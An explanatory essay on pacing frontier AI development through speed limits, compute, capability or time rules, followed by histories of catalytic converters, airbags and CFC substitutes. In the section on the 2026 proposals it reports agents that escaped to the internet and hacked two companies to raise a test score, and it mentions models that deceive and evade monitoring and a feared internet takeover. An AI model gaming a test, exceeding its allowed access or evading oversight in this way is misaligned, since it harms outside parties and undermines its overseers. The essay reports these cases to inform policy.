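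Some dangers appear only when people build or use a technology on a larger scale, so waiting alone reveals little about them. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) therefore models learning that depends on both the scale reached and the time elapsed. In each period, a developer decides how far to scale up a technology, which can mean developing it further or deploying it more widely. The technology is either good or bad, and nobody knows which at first. A larger scale increases society's gains from a good technology and its losses from a bad one. The developer always knows at least as much as the regulator and is more willing to take risks than society is, because others bear some of the harm or because the developer keeps an outsized share of the gains.

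As an example with invented numbers, suppose a developer can run a technology at half or full scale for two years. There is a 70% chance that the technology is good, in which case society gains 10 a year at half scale and 20 at full scale. If it is harmful, society loses 20 a year at half scale and 40 at full scale. Society can learn which it is from a year of use at either scale, but not from a year of laboratory testing. Once the developer has chosen a scale, nobody can reduce it. The developer receives all the gains and bears a quarter of the losses.

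| Plan | Expected gain to society | Expected gain to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Full scale at once | 4 | 22 |
| Wait a year, then full scale | 2 | 11 |
| Half scale for both years | 2 | 11 |
| Half scale for a year, then full scale only if the technology is good | 9 | 18 |

Society does best if the developer starts at half scale and expands only if the news is good. Society then gains 1 in the first year (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20) and 8 in the second (0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 20). The developer would earn more by starting at full scale.

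### A limit that moves with the evidence

An adaptive speed limit is a cap on how far a developer may scale up in each period, which the regulator moves as evidence arrives. To set it, the regulator works out what it would do with its own information if it controlled the technology itself, and makes that path the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo write it as a charge φ that depends on the developer's scale ℓ and the cap ℓ̄ at time t:

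φ_t = 0 if ℓ_t ≤ ℓ̄_t, and +∞ if ℓ_t > ℓ̄_t

In the example, the cap is half scale in the first year. It rises to full scale in the second year if the technology is good and stays at half scale otherwise. Under this cap, the developer chooses the plan worth 9 to society.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem is that this limit gives society the best worst-case result of any policy in the model, whatever the developer privately learns and however much more willing than society it is to take risks. Their argument starts with a developer who knows nothing that the regulator doesn't. No policy can then beat direct control by the regulator, and the limit produces the same result. A developer with private information may choose to go slower than the limit, but because it is more willing than society to take the risk, any further slowdown it chooses must also be good for society.

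A tax does not offer the same guarantee as the cap, because the right tax depends on the developer's preferences. The developer in the example earns 4 more by going to full scale at once than by starting small, so a tax of 5 on doing so would stop it. A developer who bore none of the losses would earn 7 more, so it would pay the tax and go ahead. The cap stops both developers, but it also holds back one who privately knows that the technology is good and cannot prove it.

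The second theorem applies when the technology has a finite number of possible scales. The adaptive speed limit is then the only policy that has the first theorem's guarantee and is also time-consistent, meaning that the regulator never has a reason to replace the rest of it. A speed limit therefore needs no promise that binds future officials. Under other policies, a developer who expected the regulator to reconsider could, for instance, stop early in the hope of better terms. But the regulator in the model wants only what is best for society, so the theorem does not cover one who gives in to lobbying.

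### What the theorems assume

The model has only one developer. With two, each has to consider that if it scales up slowly, it may lose not just time but also the market to its competitor, so a limit would have to apply to both.

The model also assumes that scaling is irreversible, and the case for a speed limit depends heavily on this. If the developer in the example could shut down a bad technology after the first year, starting at full scale would be worth 16 to society and starting at half scale only 15, so a speed limit would do slight harm. AI fits the assumption in some respects. A company can withdraw an AI model from its website, but it cannot recall copies that people have downloaded or make researchers forget a better training method.

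Finally, the regulator must be able to tell how far the technology has scaled and to enforce the cap. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the pace of research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR said that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A regulator with legal powers could demand that evidence but would still have to interpret it, and METR reported that much of it had several plausible explanations.

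Koh and Sanguanmoo do not say where a limit on AI should be. They wrote in June 2026 that AI might still be some distance from needing one, and that a 2023 call to pause large training runs looked premature in hindsight, because stronger models had not caused significant harm.

### The proposals of 2026

The following month, OpenAI disclosed the incident in which its agents reached the internet. The agents had broken into at least two other companies to raise their score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause its training, and that developers might have to slow down so that society could prepare for new capabilities.

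A week after the disclosure, AI company employees published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. More than 1,200 had signed by the next day, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support international work on technical and governance methods for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Because the letter asked for the means to slow down if necessary, people who disagreed about whether to slow down could all sign it. OpenAI endorsed it in a statement that placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

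The letter mentions automated development because AI now does much of the work of building AI. Recursive self-improvement is the point at which an AI system could design and develop its own successor without people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company has not reached that point, but reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average between 2021 and 2025. If each model speeds up work on the next, there is less time to check each one.

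In August the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, offered some ways to slow down. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, define pacing as moderating when AI above a given level of capability arrives in a country or in the world. They list four options, which they call tentative:

- A temporary pause on improving the most capable models. A government could enforce it by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers.
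- Minimum shares of computing power, for example 70% for customers and 25% for safety research. Companies would publish nearly everything they produced with the safety share, so auditors would not have to judge which research counted as safety.
- A limit on which models may help with AI research. A company might have to wait nine months after training a model before using it this way.
- A maximum level of risk, judged by independent assessors, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month.

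They would start with the simple options and move to the more demanding ones, choosing either the second or the third along the way. The example shares in the second option would leave only 5% of computing power for everything else, including all work on new capabilities. The example in the fourth option is surprisingly lax, because a company that stayed exactly at a 1% monthly risk for a year would run a total risk of about 11% (1 − 0.99^12).

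In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave two reasons for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build it. The second was that a group of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's but more capable could do catastrophic damage. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet. The essay proposed that companies give outside evaluators access like an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on limits with their governments' help, and that those governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

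In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned this into an outline for legislation. The legislation would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI can improve itself, and broaden powers to pace development. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version for itself and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the company may lengthen the 14 days over time.

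A wait of this kind limits how often AI can improve itself. If each new model must sit idle for 90 days before working on its successor, there can be at most four rounds of self-improvement a year, however fast everything else becomes. A 60-day wait allows six rounds and a 14-day wait allows 26. The rule therefore hardly affects a company that takes a year to develop each model, but constrains one that takes a month much more.

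The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Anthropic's 14-day wait is absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the AI companies to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who should stop the car rather than just slow down. He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of recursive self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks. Six waits of 60 to 90 days add up to between 12 and 18 months, close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the danger. Both totals are upper bounds on the delay, because a company can keep working with its older models during each wait.

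### Compute, capability or time

A pacing law needs a metric, and the main candidates are the computing power developers use, the capability of their models and the time they wait between steps.

Compute is an attractive target for regulation because chips are physical and auditors can count them. But counting the operations used to train a single model may miss the most capable models. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called this bad news for any agreement that relies on checking compute, because smaller, less visible clusters could train dangerous models sooner than planners had assumed. A reply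 pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may still have exceeded 10^26 operations.

MIRI puts the speed of Nvidia's H100 chip at about 10^15 operations a second, so 10,000 chips running at full speed would perform 10^26 operations in roughly four months. That is far beyond a hobbyist's means but within reach of many companies and governments. A threshold of 10^26 operations would have exempted most of a leading developer's models, while a much lower one would cover many developers who are far from the frontier.

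Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose regulating how companies use all their computing power. In their example, the share that goes to research on new capabilities falls from 66% to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers. Companies would log the purpose, chips and data of every job and publish the totals. Dean and Larsen concede that a company determined to cheat could get around simple logs, but they estimate that stronger audits could hold the error to about 6%.

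Capability is closer to what people worry about, but it is harder to define. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies agree on common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. Researchers often express the loss as perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts better. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the words that actually came next. If a model gave two words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the geometric mean would be 1/4 and the perplexity would be 4.

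Kaplan welcomed the idea but found three faults in it. The loss does not reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from rewards. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a composite measure of ability, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's essay. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

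Kaplan's second objection is that a company could make its loss look worse without making its model less useful. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the absurd example of a model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing that letter, but it could otherwise be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick, but they might struggle to tell whether an unusual training method was meant to inflate the loss.

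The third fault is that a limit on pretraining would give companies a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could increase the risk of models pursuing aims that people did not intend. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan also points out that companies could spend the delay finding better ways to train models (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Kaplan would therefore also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research.

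A limit based on elapsed time doesn't require a theory of capability, and a company cannot easily disguise the date it finished training a model. But someone still has to decide which models are strong enough for the limit to apply, and what counts as helping to build the next one. For example, an engineer who asks a new model to fix a bug in ordinary office software may also be improving the software used to train its successor.

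Each kind of limit also lets unused progress accumulate, which Larsen and colleagues call an overhang. If the limit fails, the developer can catch up quickly.

| What the rule limits | What developers could still improve | What accumulates |
|---|---|---|
| Share of compute for capability research | The efficiency of that research | Computing power that a company could switch back |
| Pretraining loss | Models' skills, through reinforcement learning | Better pretraining methods that nobody has used at full scale |
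| Time before a model may help build the next | The next model, with help from older ones | Finished models that are more capable than the ones doing the research |

Larsen and colleagues think a delay is worthwhile even if it creates an overhang, unless the faster progress later does more harm than the extra time did good. Regulators can also lift a limit gradually. Larsen and colleagues support Pachocki's proposal even in its simple form, although they prefer other measures. They would also like to restrict new pretraining methods, which would be as intrusive as MIRI's limits on research.

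### Vague terms, rivals and capture

Companies can endorse pacing without agreeing to much, because its key terms are still unsettled. Pachocki's limits would hold until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached "a certain concrete milestone", which Pachocki did not specify, and the proposal names nobody to judge whether a company has complied. Larsen and colleagues reply that companies could start with an imperfect standard and improve it as they found its flaws, provided a reasonable third party judged disputes. This is a fair defence of a voluntary standard, but a law with penalties needs clearer terms from the start, since a company is entitled to know in advance what it may not do.

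The danger of falling behind is more serious. Axios describes a slowdown as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each gains by defecting. If one company waits 90 days and its competitors do not, it falls 90 days behind and the world may be no safer. This probably explains much of the gap between the 14 days Anthropic accepted alone and the 60 to 90 Amodei wants for everyone. Coordination between companies also raises legal difficulties, and Amodei says some of the most useful forms of coordination would need government support.

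A law binding every American company would remove the dilemma between those companies, but not the one with China. Lifland and colleagues respond that slower American progress would also slow Chinese companies, because they would have less capable models to learn from and worse methods to steal. This argument holds only to the extent that Chinese progress depends on American work.

Critics also distrust the people asking for limits. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning that competition when its chief executive proposed slowing it. Karpf asks whether the industry should police itself at all. Stigler's theory of regulatory capture is a good reason to ask, since a leading company can gain from rules that keep competitors from overtaking it. Amodei acknowledges that being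 ahead gives Anthropic more influence over other companies' safety practices but also speeds up the field.

How much a limit would favour the leading company depends on its form. A cap on capability binds the leader first and lets the others catch up until they reach it. A waiting period does much the same, because it applies to models that advance the frontier. Requirements for detailed logs and resident auditors cost small companies more relative to their size, and a rule that fixed each company's share of new chips would preserve the existing order. The way capability is measured also affects how much a limit favours the leader, and the two best-known proposals for measuring it come from senior scientists at companies that the limits would bind. Their arguments may be sound, but a government should test them on data that the companies did not select.

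Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* provides some of that data on how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the company's agents and how the company allocates compute. Anthropic says that embedded evaluators will monitor these figures. The figures will be most useful if other companies publish comparable ones and outsiders can check them. METR's redacted report shows that giving evaluators access does not by itself let the public check such figures.

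### Whether a slower pace changes direction

Amodei rejects the 2023 proposals for a pause because nobody then had a good use for the time. Amodei compares studying the risks of those early models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Models in 2026 can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study the behaviour they want to prevent. This suggests that the best time to slow down is when models are capable enough for useful safety research but not yet capable enough to cause a disaster. That point is difficult to identify, and stopping well before it would leave safety researchers without the models they need to study.

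Koh and Sanguanmoo extend their model so that a bad technology can become good as people find remedies, which are harder to find at a larger scale. In the earlier example, suppose a year at half scale gives people an even chance of fixing a bad technology, and nobody can fix one running at full scale. Starting small is then worth 15 to society instead of 9, while going to full scale at once is still worth 4. The case for a speed limit becomes much stronger if people can use the time to repair the technology as well as learn about it.

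The benefit of limiting the pace of AI development depends on slowing work on capabilities more than safety research. Suppose that AI will reach a dangerous level in two years and that safety research needs three years to prepare for it. If a rule halves the speed of all AI research, the danger arrives in four years and the preparations take six, so the gap grows from one year to two. If the rule halves only the speed of work on capabilities, the danger arrives in four years and the preparations still take three. The second rule is a form of differential technological development, the policy Bostrom proposed.

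A minimum share of compute for safety research is meant to bring about the second case, so it directs AI development as well as limiting its pace. Safety research is hard to separate from other research, because learning to control a model often makes it more useful, and companies would have an incentive to choose safety projects with commercial value. Publishing the results, as Lifland and colleagues suggest, would reduce that incentive because competitors could use them too, but it could also spread capable methods to developers whom nobody is monitoring.

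Lifland and colleagues prefer a limit on risk itself, which would do the most to direct development. It is a performance standard, so companies might agree to use AI methods that were safer but ten times less efficient in order to keep developing. A company that could show its next model was safe would not have to slow down at all. But assessors would have to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened, and Lifland and colleagues admit that such judgements are subjective and open to abuse. A limit on the pace of AI, like the FAA's 1973 limit on speed, is a proxy for a harm that nobody can yet measure well, and it gives developers no credit for a safer design.

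## Does regulation change what gets invented?

A new rule can change what companies sell without changing what anyone invents. A carmaker that faces a stricter exhaust limit may fit a device developed years earlier. If the device is new, engineers might have been about to invent it anyway, or they may have dropped more useful work to develop it. Convincing evidence therefore has to show whether the technology already existed, what engineers would have done without the rule, and what other work they gave up.

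The American car industry offers something close to a natural experiment, because around 1970 federal agencies ordered the same manufacturers to cut exhaust emissions and to protect people in crashes. No car then on sale could meet either requirement. Most new cars had catalytic converters by 1975, but airbags did not become standard equipment until the late 1980s.

### Converters before the law

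A catalytic converter uses a catalyst, a substance that speeds up a chemical reaction without being used up, to turn harmful exhaust gases into less harmful ones. Eugene Houdry, an engineer whose refining process had helped make petrol plentiful, built a basic version for cars in the 1950s, according to Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s*. Other companies already sold converters for mining machinery.

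According to *Case Study of the Innovation Process* (Dexter, 1979), a history written for the US government, carmakers' researchers reported in 1957 that catalytic converters were the most promising way to remove hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) from exhaust. They also warned against expecting them soon, because the devices were bulky and hot, and the lead in petrol ruined the catalyst.

In 1963 California's legislature authorised the state to require exhaust controls once it had certified that practical devices were available at a reasonable cost. The carmakers said in March 1964 that they could not be ready before the 1967 model year. In June the state certified four devices, three of them converters made by outside suppliers. In August the carmakers announced that they could be ready for 1966 after all, with their own devices. These changed the fuel mixture and spark timing instead of using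 a converter, and most added an air pump.

Because the limit was modest, manufacturers made only modest engineering changes, even though a more powerful device was available. The federal government later accused them of conspiring for years to keep emission controls off the market, and they settled the case. But they also had little to gain from selling cleaner cars. Phil Myers, president of the Society of Automotive Engineers, argued in a 1970 paper quoted by Johnson that buyers would not voluntarily pay extra for emission control, however much society needed it. Without a stricter rule, manufacturers would probably not have brought converters from mines to cars.

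### The 1970 law and its delays

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required new cars to emit 90% less hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide by the 1975 model year, and 90% less nitrogen oxide by 1976. Cars had to stay within the limits for 50,000 miles. Congress knew that no car on sale could meet these requirements. Lee Iacocca, then a senior executive at Ford, warned of "irreparable damage to the American economy".

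The head of the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), William Ruckelshaus, could postpone the limits by only one year, and only if the carmakers had tried in good faith and still lacked the technology to meet them. He refused to grant a delay in May 1972. Four manufacturers sued, and in February 1973 a federal appeals court ordered him to reconsider, reasoning that wrongly refusing a delay would do more harm than wrongly granting one.

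Ruckelshaus granted the delay in April 1973, in a ruling printed in the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973). By then he thought models accounting for 66% of sales could almost certainly pass the original tests. His main worry was production, since nobody had made ten million converters in a year and a failure could stop assembly lines. He therefore set interim limits that would require converters on all new passenger cars in California, about a tenth of the market. Elsewhere he set looser limits that he expected most models to meet without converters.

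California could have separate limits because federal law lets it set stricter standards than the rest of the country if the EPA grants a waiver. The state was also too large a market for carmakers to abandon. Congress has since overturned three of California's more recent waivers, so a future government may not be able to try out a technology there in the same way.

The table gives the limits, with figures from the ruling, Dexter and Lee and colleagues.

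| Grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars without controls | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| Federal limit, 1974 | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| Original target of the 1970 law | 0.41 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| California limit, 1975 | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Limit in other states, 1975 | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| Federal limit, 1981 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 1.0 |

Regulators who force technology usually depend on the regulated industry for information, but Ruckelshaus could also draw on catalyst makers, who wanted a new market and publicly contradicted their customers, the carmakers. Engelhard, a precious-metals company, announced in 1972 that a converter had met the 1975 limits for the full 50,000 miles. Ford replied that Engelhard had used lead-free petrol and the wrong driving pattern. Engelhard's officials said Chrysler had dropped Engelhard as a supplier to punish it, which Chrysler denied.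 The historian Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* describes how the EPA's assessments and hearings between 1972 and 1975 produced technical knowledge that both regulators and companies could use. Ruckelshaus also weighed each witness's interests, and he took the warnings about production seriously partly because some came from catalyst suppliers, who stood to lose from a delay.

Converters went on more 1975 cars than Ruckelshaus had expected the limits to require. General Motors (GM), the largest carmaker, fitted them to all its cars, including small ones that could have met the limits without them. Chrysler, which had argued against converters, had to fit them to 75% of its cars, and Ford fitted them to 70%. GM had found that an engine with a converter could be tuned to use less fuel. The law had also led GM to invest in converters, roughly $215 million by one estimate, and this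 investment gave it a reason to defend the law. When Ford and Chrysler asked Congress to freeze the limits at their 1974 level, GM testified that converters were ready.

Regulators and Congress still postponed the full limits several times. The hydrocarbon limit took effect in 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit in 1981, five and six years late. Congress also loosened the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile. Iacocca's prediction was badly wrong, but the carmakers were right that they could not meet the original timetable for every model.

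The cost was substantial but not ruinous. Ruckelshaus expected the controls on a 1975 car with a converter to cost about $160 more than those on a 1973 car, and a later EPA study put the cost of the full 90% cut at $746 a car. A report for the California Air Resources Board found that new car prices did not appear to reflect the whole cost, so manufacturers probably absorbed some of it.

### How the two converters work

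The converters of 1975 contained an oxidation catalyst, usually platinum, on a ceramic honeycomb or pellets. As exhaust passes over the metal, carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons react with oxygen to form carbon dioxide and water. Lead coats the metal and stops the reaction, so the EPA had to make petrol stations sell unleaded fuel. Lead pollution then fell too. Live Science reports that Los Angeles air contained 50 times as much lead in the 1970s as it does now.

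Nitrogen oxides need the opposite treatment, because they become harmless by losing oxygen. They form when fuel burns very hot, but hot, thorough burning also keeps hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide low. Engineers at first cooled the burning by feeding some exhaust back into the engine and delaying the spark, but this made the cars use more fuel and drive badly.

A three-way catalyst deals with all three pollutants by adding another metal, rhodium. It works well only when the engine burns about 14.5 parts of air to one part of fuel. Extra air leaves too much nitrogen oxide in the exhaust, while extra fuel leaves too much carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon. A sensor measures the oxygen in the exhaust, and a small computer uses the reading to adjust the fuel supply continuously and keep the mixture within this narrow range.

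The catalyst maker UOP proposed a three-way converter in 1973. A GM vice president called it "a theoretical possibility" in early 1975. In June 1976 California published tests of a Volvo fitted with one. The car emitted 0.20 grams of hydrocarbons, 2.8 of carbon monoxide and 0.17 of nitrogen oxides per mile, well below the limits that American carmakers were opposing as impossible to meet. It also used less fuel than the dirtier Volvos sold in other states. Engelhard made the catalyst and the German company Bosch made the sensor. Volvo and Saab took the risk because rising wages and a strong currency were making Swedish cars expensive in America, and both wanted a technical selling point. GM soon planned to put three-way converters on all its 1981 cars.

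The oxidation catalyst was a known device that the law pushed engineers to make durable and cheap. The three-way system was much closer to a new invention, even though chemists had known for some years that rhodium would work. Engineers had to join a catalyst, a sensor and a computer into one system that could survive in a car. (Decades later, engine computers also made it possible to cheat on emission tests.)

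The rules held back alternatives to the catalytic converter. In 1972 the EPA certified a Honda engine that met the original 1975 limits without a converter. Chrysler was developing an engine that saved petrol by burning 18 parts of air to one of fuel. Neither could easily meet the strictest nitrogen oxide limits. Chrysler cut the number of 1976 cars with its new engine from 200,000 to 65,000, and some observers blamed the regulations more than technical trouble. Although the limits did not mention converters, they favoured them over rival designs. Dexter wondered in 1979 whether the converter's success would stifle an alternative that might eventually have been better. Nobody can know, because companies mostly stopped developing the alternatives.

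### Why airbags took so much longer

By 1970 most cars had seat belts, but only 25–30% of motorists wore them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) therefore required protection that worked without any action by the driver, in front seats by July 1973 and in all seats a year later. The rule set a limit on injuries to a crash dummy, though the transport secretary made clear he expected manufacturers to use airbags.

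GM fitted airbags to 1,000 Chevrolets for a trial in 1973 and ordered 100,000 sets of crash sensors. It sold only about 10,000 cars with airbags between 1974 and 1976, then stopped offering them. Ford preferred an interlock that kept a car from starting until the people in front buckled their belts, and NHTSA accepted it as an alternative. After further delays, the agency cancelled the rule in 1981 under President Reagan. The Supreme Court overturned the cancellation in 1983, and in 1984 NHTSA brought back a version covering 10% of 1987 models and all cars by the 1990 model year. Chrysler made airbags standard in its American cars in 1988.

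Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, argue that the political and regulatory process explains why catalytic converters succeeded so much sooner than airbags, and that complexity and cost do not. The EPA could postpone its exhaust limits by only one year without an act of Congress, while NHTSA could postpone its own deadlines. Carmakers therefore took a bigger risk by doing nothing about exhaust than by doing nothing about airbags.

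Lee and colleagues object that this treats technology as a black box. The sale of a car with an airbag in 1974 does not prove that the airbag was ready, especially when carmakers and their suppliers had to develop the system together. Early airbags raised serious safety concerns about people sitting out of position, and an airbag that protected an adult dummy was not necessarily safe for a child in the front seat. A 1998 law called for designs that would do less harm to infants and children.

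The legal explanation also needs some revision, because the exhaust limits were postponed almost as often as the airbag rule. A court forced the first delay, and the EPA and Congress granted the rest. But each postponement left a weaker limit in place that was still strict enough to keep converters on most cars, while California kept a stricter one. No weaker requirement of this kind kept airbags in production. Some scholars say that defeats in court led NHTSA to give up making rules, but Coglianese, in testimony to the US Senate, disputed that it ever gave up. He thought falling public support and changing budgets were more plausible reasons for the trends in its rulemaking.

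How much regulation contributed to the return of airbags is also unclear. The policy scholar John Graham concluded in 1989 that carmakers were mainly responding to customers who had become willing to pay for safety. But carmakers made airbags standard just as the restored rule was taking effect, so we can't separate the two causes by timing.

### What patents can measure

Researchers usually measure the direction of invention with patents, because each one has a date, an owner and a description of the technology. They normally sort patents by application date, which is closer to the moment of invention than the approval date. Patent counts miss inventions that companies keep secret, and a trivial change counts as much as a breakthrough. A rise in one field may also reflect only a general rise in patenting, so a study of direction needs another field for comparison.

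Legal Planet's *Weakening Vehicle Standards Ignores Decades of Successful Innovation* (2018) says patenting in emission control rose sharply each time the standards tightened. Lee and colleagues tested a similar claim. They searched US patents by keyword and by official class, read the abstracts to remove irrelevant patents, and found 2,108 on emission control and 6,357 on car safety from 1968 to 1998.

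They then used a negative binomial regression, a method for explaining counts that vary more than pure chance would produce. In their model, the expected number of patents in a year depends on three things:

expected patents = exp(β₀ + β₁ × log(compliance cost a year earlier) + β₂ × all car patents + year effect)

Compliance cost, the cost of the required devices, is a proxy for how strict the rules were. The count of all car patents controls for general trends in the industry, and a year effect controls for anything else unusual about a particular year.

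For safety technology, a doubling of compliance cost was associated with about 28% more patents the following year (β₁ = 0.356, statistically significant). For airbags alone, the increase was nearly 90% (β₁ = 0.907), while seat belts showed no significant effect. For emissions technology, β₁ was −0.085, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, even though regulators had forced emissions technology more successfully than safety technology.

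Lee and colleagues attribute this to the lack of new federal emission limits in the 1980s. Costs stayed high because cars still had converters, but inventors had no new reason to invent. The researchers therefore rely on the year effects instead of costs. These were high in the 1970s, fell in the 1980s and rose again before stricter limits arrived in 1994. They estimate that, other things being equal, inventors applied for about seven times as many emission patents in 1976 as in 1985.

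That pattern is suggestive but weak evidence of cause. The 1970s also brought two oil crises, Japanese competition and cheap microprocessors, any of which could have led to more work on engines. The regression adds very little evidence. The averages in the paper imply that the emissions data consist of 31 yearly totals, and 28 of those years have their own year effect, so the estimate for compliance cost rests on the other three. The safety regression has much the same problem. Its cost figures also include airbags that manufacturers fitted before any law specifically required them, so growing demand for safety could have raised both costs and patents.

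The airbag year effects offer some support for Gerard and Lave. With costs and general car patenting held constant, the estimates imply about 92% fewer airbag patents in 1976 than in 1971. Inventors lost interest as the deadline slipped and GM's airbags failed to sell. If technical difficulty had been the main obstacle, a serious attempt to overcome it should have kept patenting high for longer.

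For emissions, what companies did is better evidence of causation than the regression. Carmakers rejected converters in 1964, when they could meet the limit without them, and spent heavily on them after 1970, when they could not. Foreign companies took out about 59% of the American emission patents, so a rule in one large market influenced research well beyond it. Suppliers of chemicals and electronics also entered a business that carmakers had kept to themselves, which Stigler's theory of capture would not predict.

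Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether this research displaced other projects. They still see their results as supporting what they call a narrow version of the Porter hypothesis, which holds that certain kinds of environmental regulation stimulate innovation.

### The Montreal Protocol and substitutes for CFCs

Unlike Lee and colleagues, Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, could compare the affected technologies with similar ones that the Montreal Protocol did not affect. The 1987 protocol committed its members to cut the production and use of CFCs by half by 1998, and amendments in 1990 and 1992 made this a complete ban. Pump sprays had been an easy replacement for aerosols, but refrigerators, air conditioners and many foams needed new chemicals.

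Under the treaty, members also limited their trade with non-members in ozone-depleting chemicals and products that contained them, and threatened to ban products made with them. A company could not escape the treaty's limits by moving its factory to a non-member country and exporting from there. It could also expect its competitors to face the same limits, which made research on substitutes a safer investment.

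Dugoua listed 14 chemicals that experts considered the best candidates to replace CFCs and searched for their names in about 2.6 million US patents and 1.8 million scientific articles. She found them in 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles. For comparison, she used industrial chemicals such as benzene and formaldehyde, which the United States regulates as hazardous air pollutants but which are unrelated to ozone.

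A difference-in-differences estimate subtracts the change in patents on the comparison chemicals from the change in patents on the substitutes, which removes trends common to both. By this estimate, the protocol raised patents on CFC substitutes by about 400% and articles by about 500%. A second method, synthetic control, compares the substitutes with a weighted blend of the comparison chemicals, chosen to match the substitutes as closely as possible before 1987. It gave smaller increases, about 135% for patents and 180% for articles.

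The gap between the two estimates affects how much innovation can be credited to the regime after Montreal. A research centre's summary of *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* says the regime triggered almost all the science and innovation on CFC substitutes. But if the increase was 135%, roughly two-fifths of the patents or more would have appeared anyway. Even a 135% increase is a very large effect. Dugoua's paper later appeared in the *Review of Economics and Statistics* in 2025.

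A common objection is that the substitutes already existed. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, for instance, wrote that American manufacturers had already begun moving to safe alternatives, which would mean that the treaty followed the invention. Chemists had known the relevant families of molecules since the 1930s, and companies already made two of the candidates. But nobody had a cheap way to make most of them in bulk, enough knowledge of their toxicity, or equipment designed to use them. The catalytic converter was in a similar position in 1970.

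Companies might also have finished the research in secret and waited for the treaty before patenting it. Dugoua argues that patents would then have jumped right after 1987, but they rose gradually, and the increase became statistically significant only in 1989. Some work may still have been hidden, but a gradual rise fits new research better. There is also little sign in the negotiations that a finished technology drove them. Their outcome was uncertain until the end, when Reagan, who had twice had skin cancer removed, unexpectedly overruled his officials and approved the agreement.

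The best evidence of what would have happened without the treaty comes from a few years earlier. Some manufacturers began work on substitutes in the late 1970s, when they expected regulation. They kept the knowledge they had gained but stopped the work around 1981, because the substitutes would cost two to five times as much as CFCs and the threat of new rules had faded.

Public alarm is harder to rule out as a cause of the increase in patents, because in March 1988 scientists attributed the ozone hole over Antarctica to CFCs. Dugoua looked separately at substitutes not used in consumer appliances and found a similar rise in patents. Customers' worries therefore probably do not explain most of the increase, though public alarm could have convinced companies that stricter rules were coming. The study also cannot isolate the effect of the trade clauses, because they applied alongside the rest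 of the treaty.

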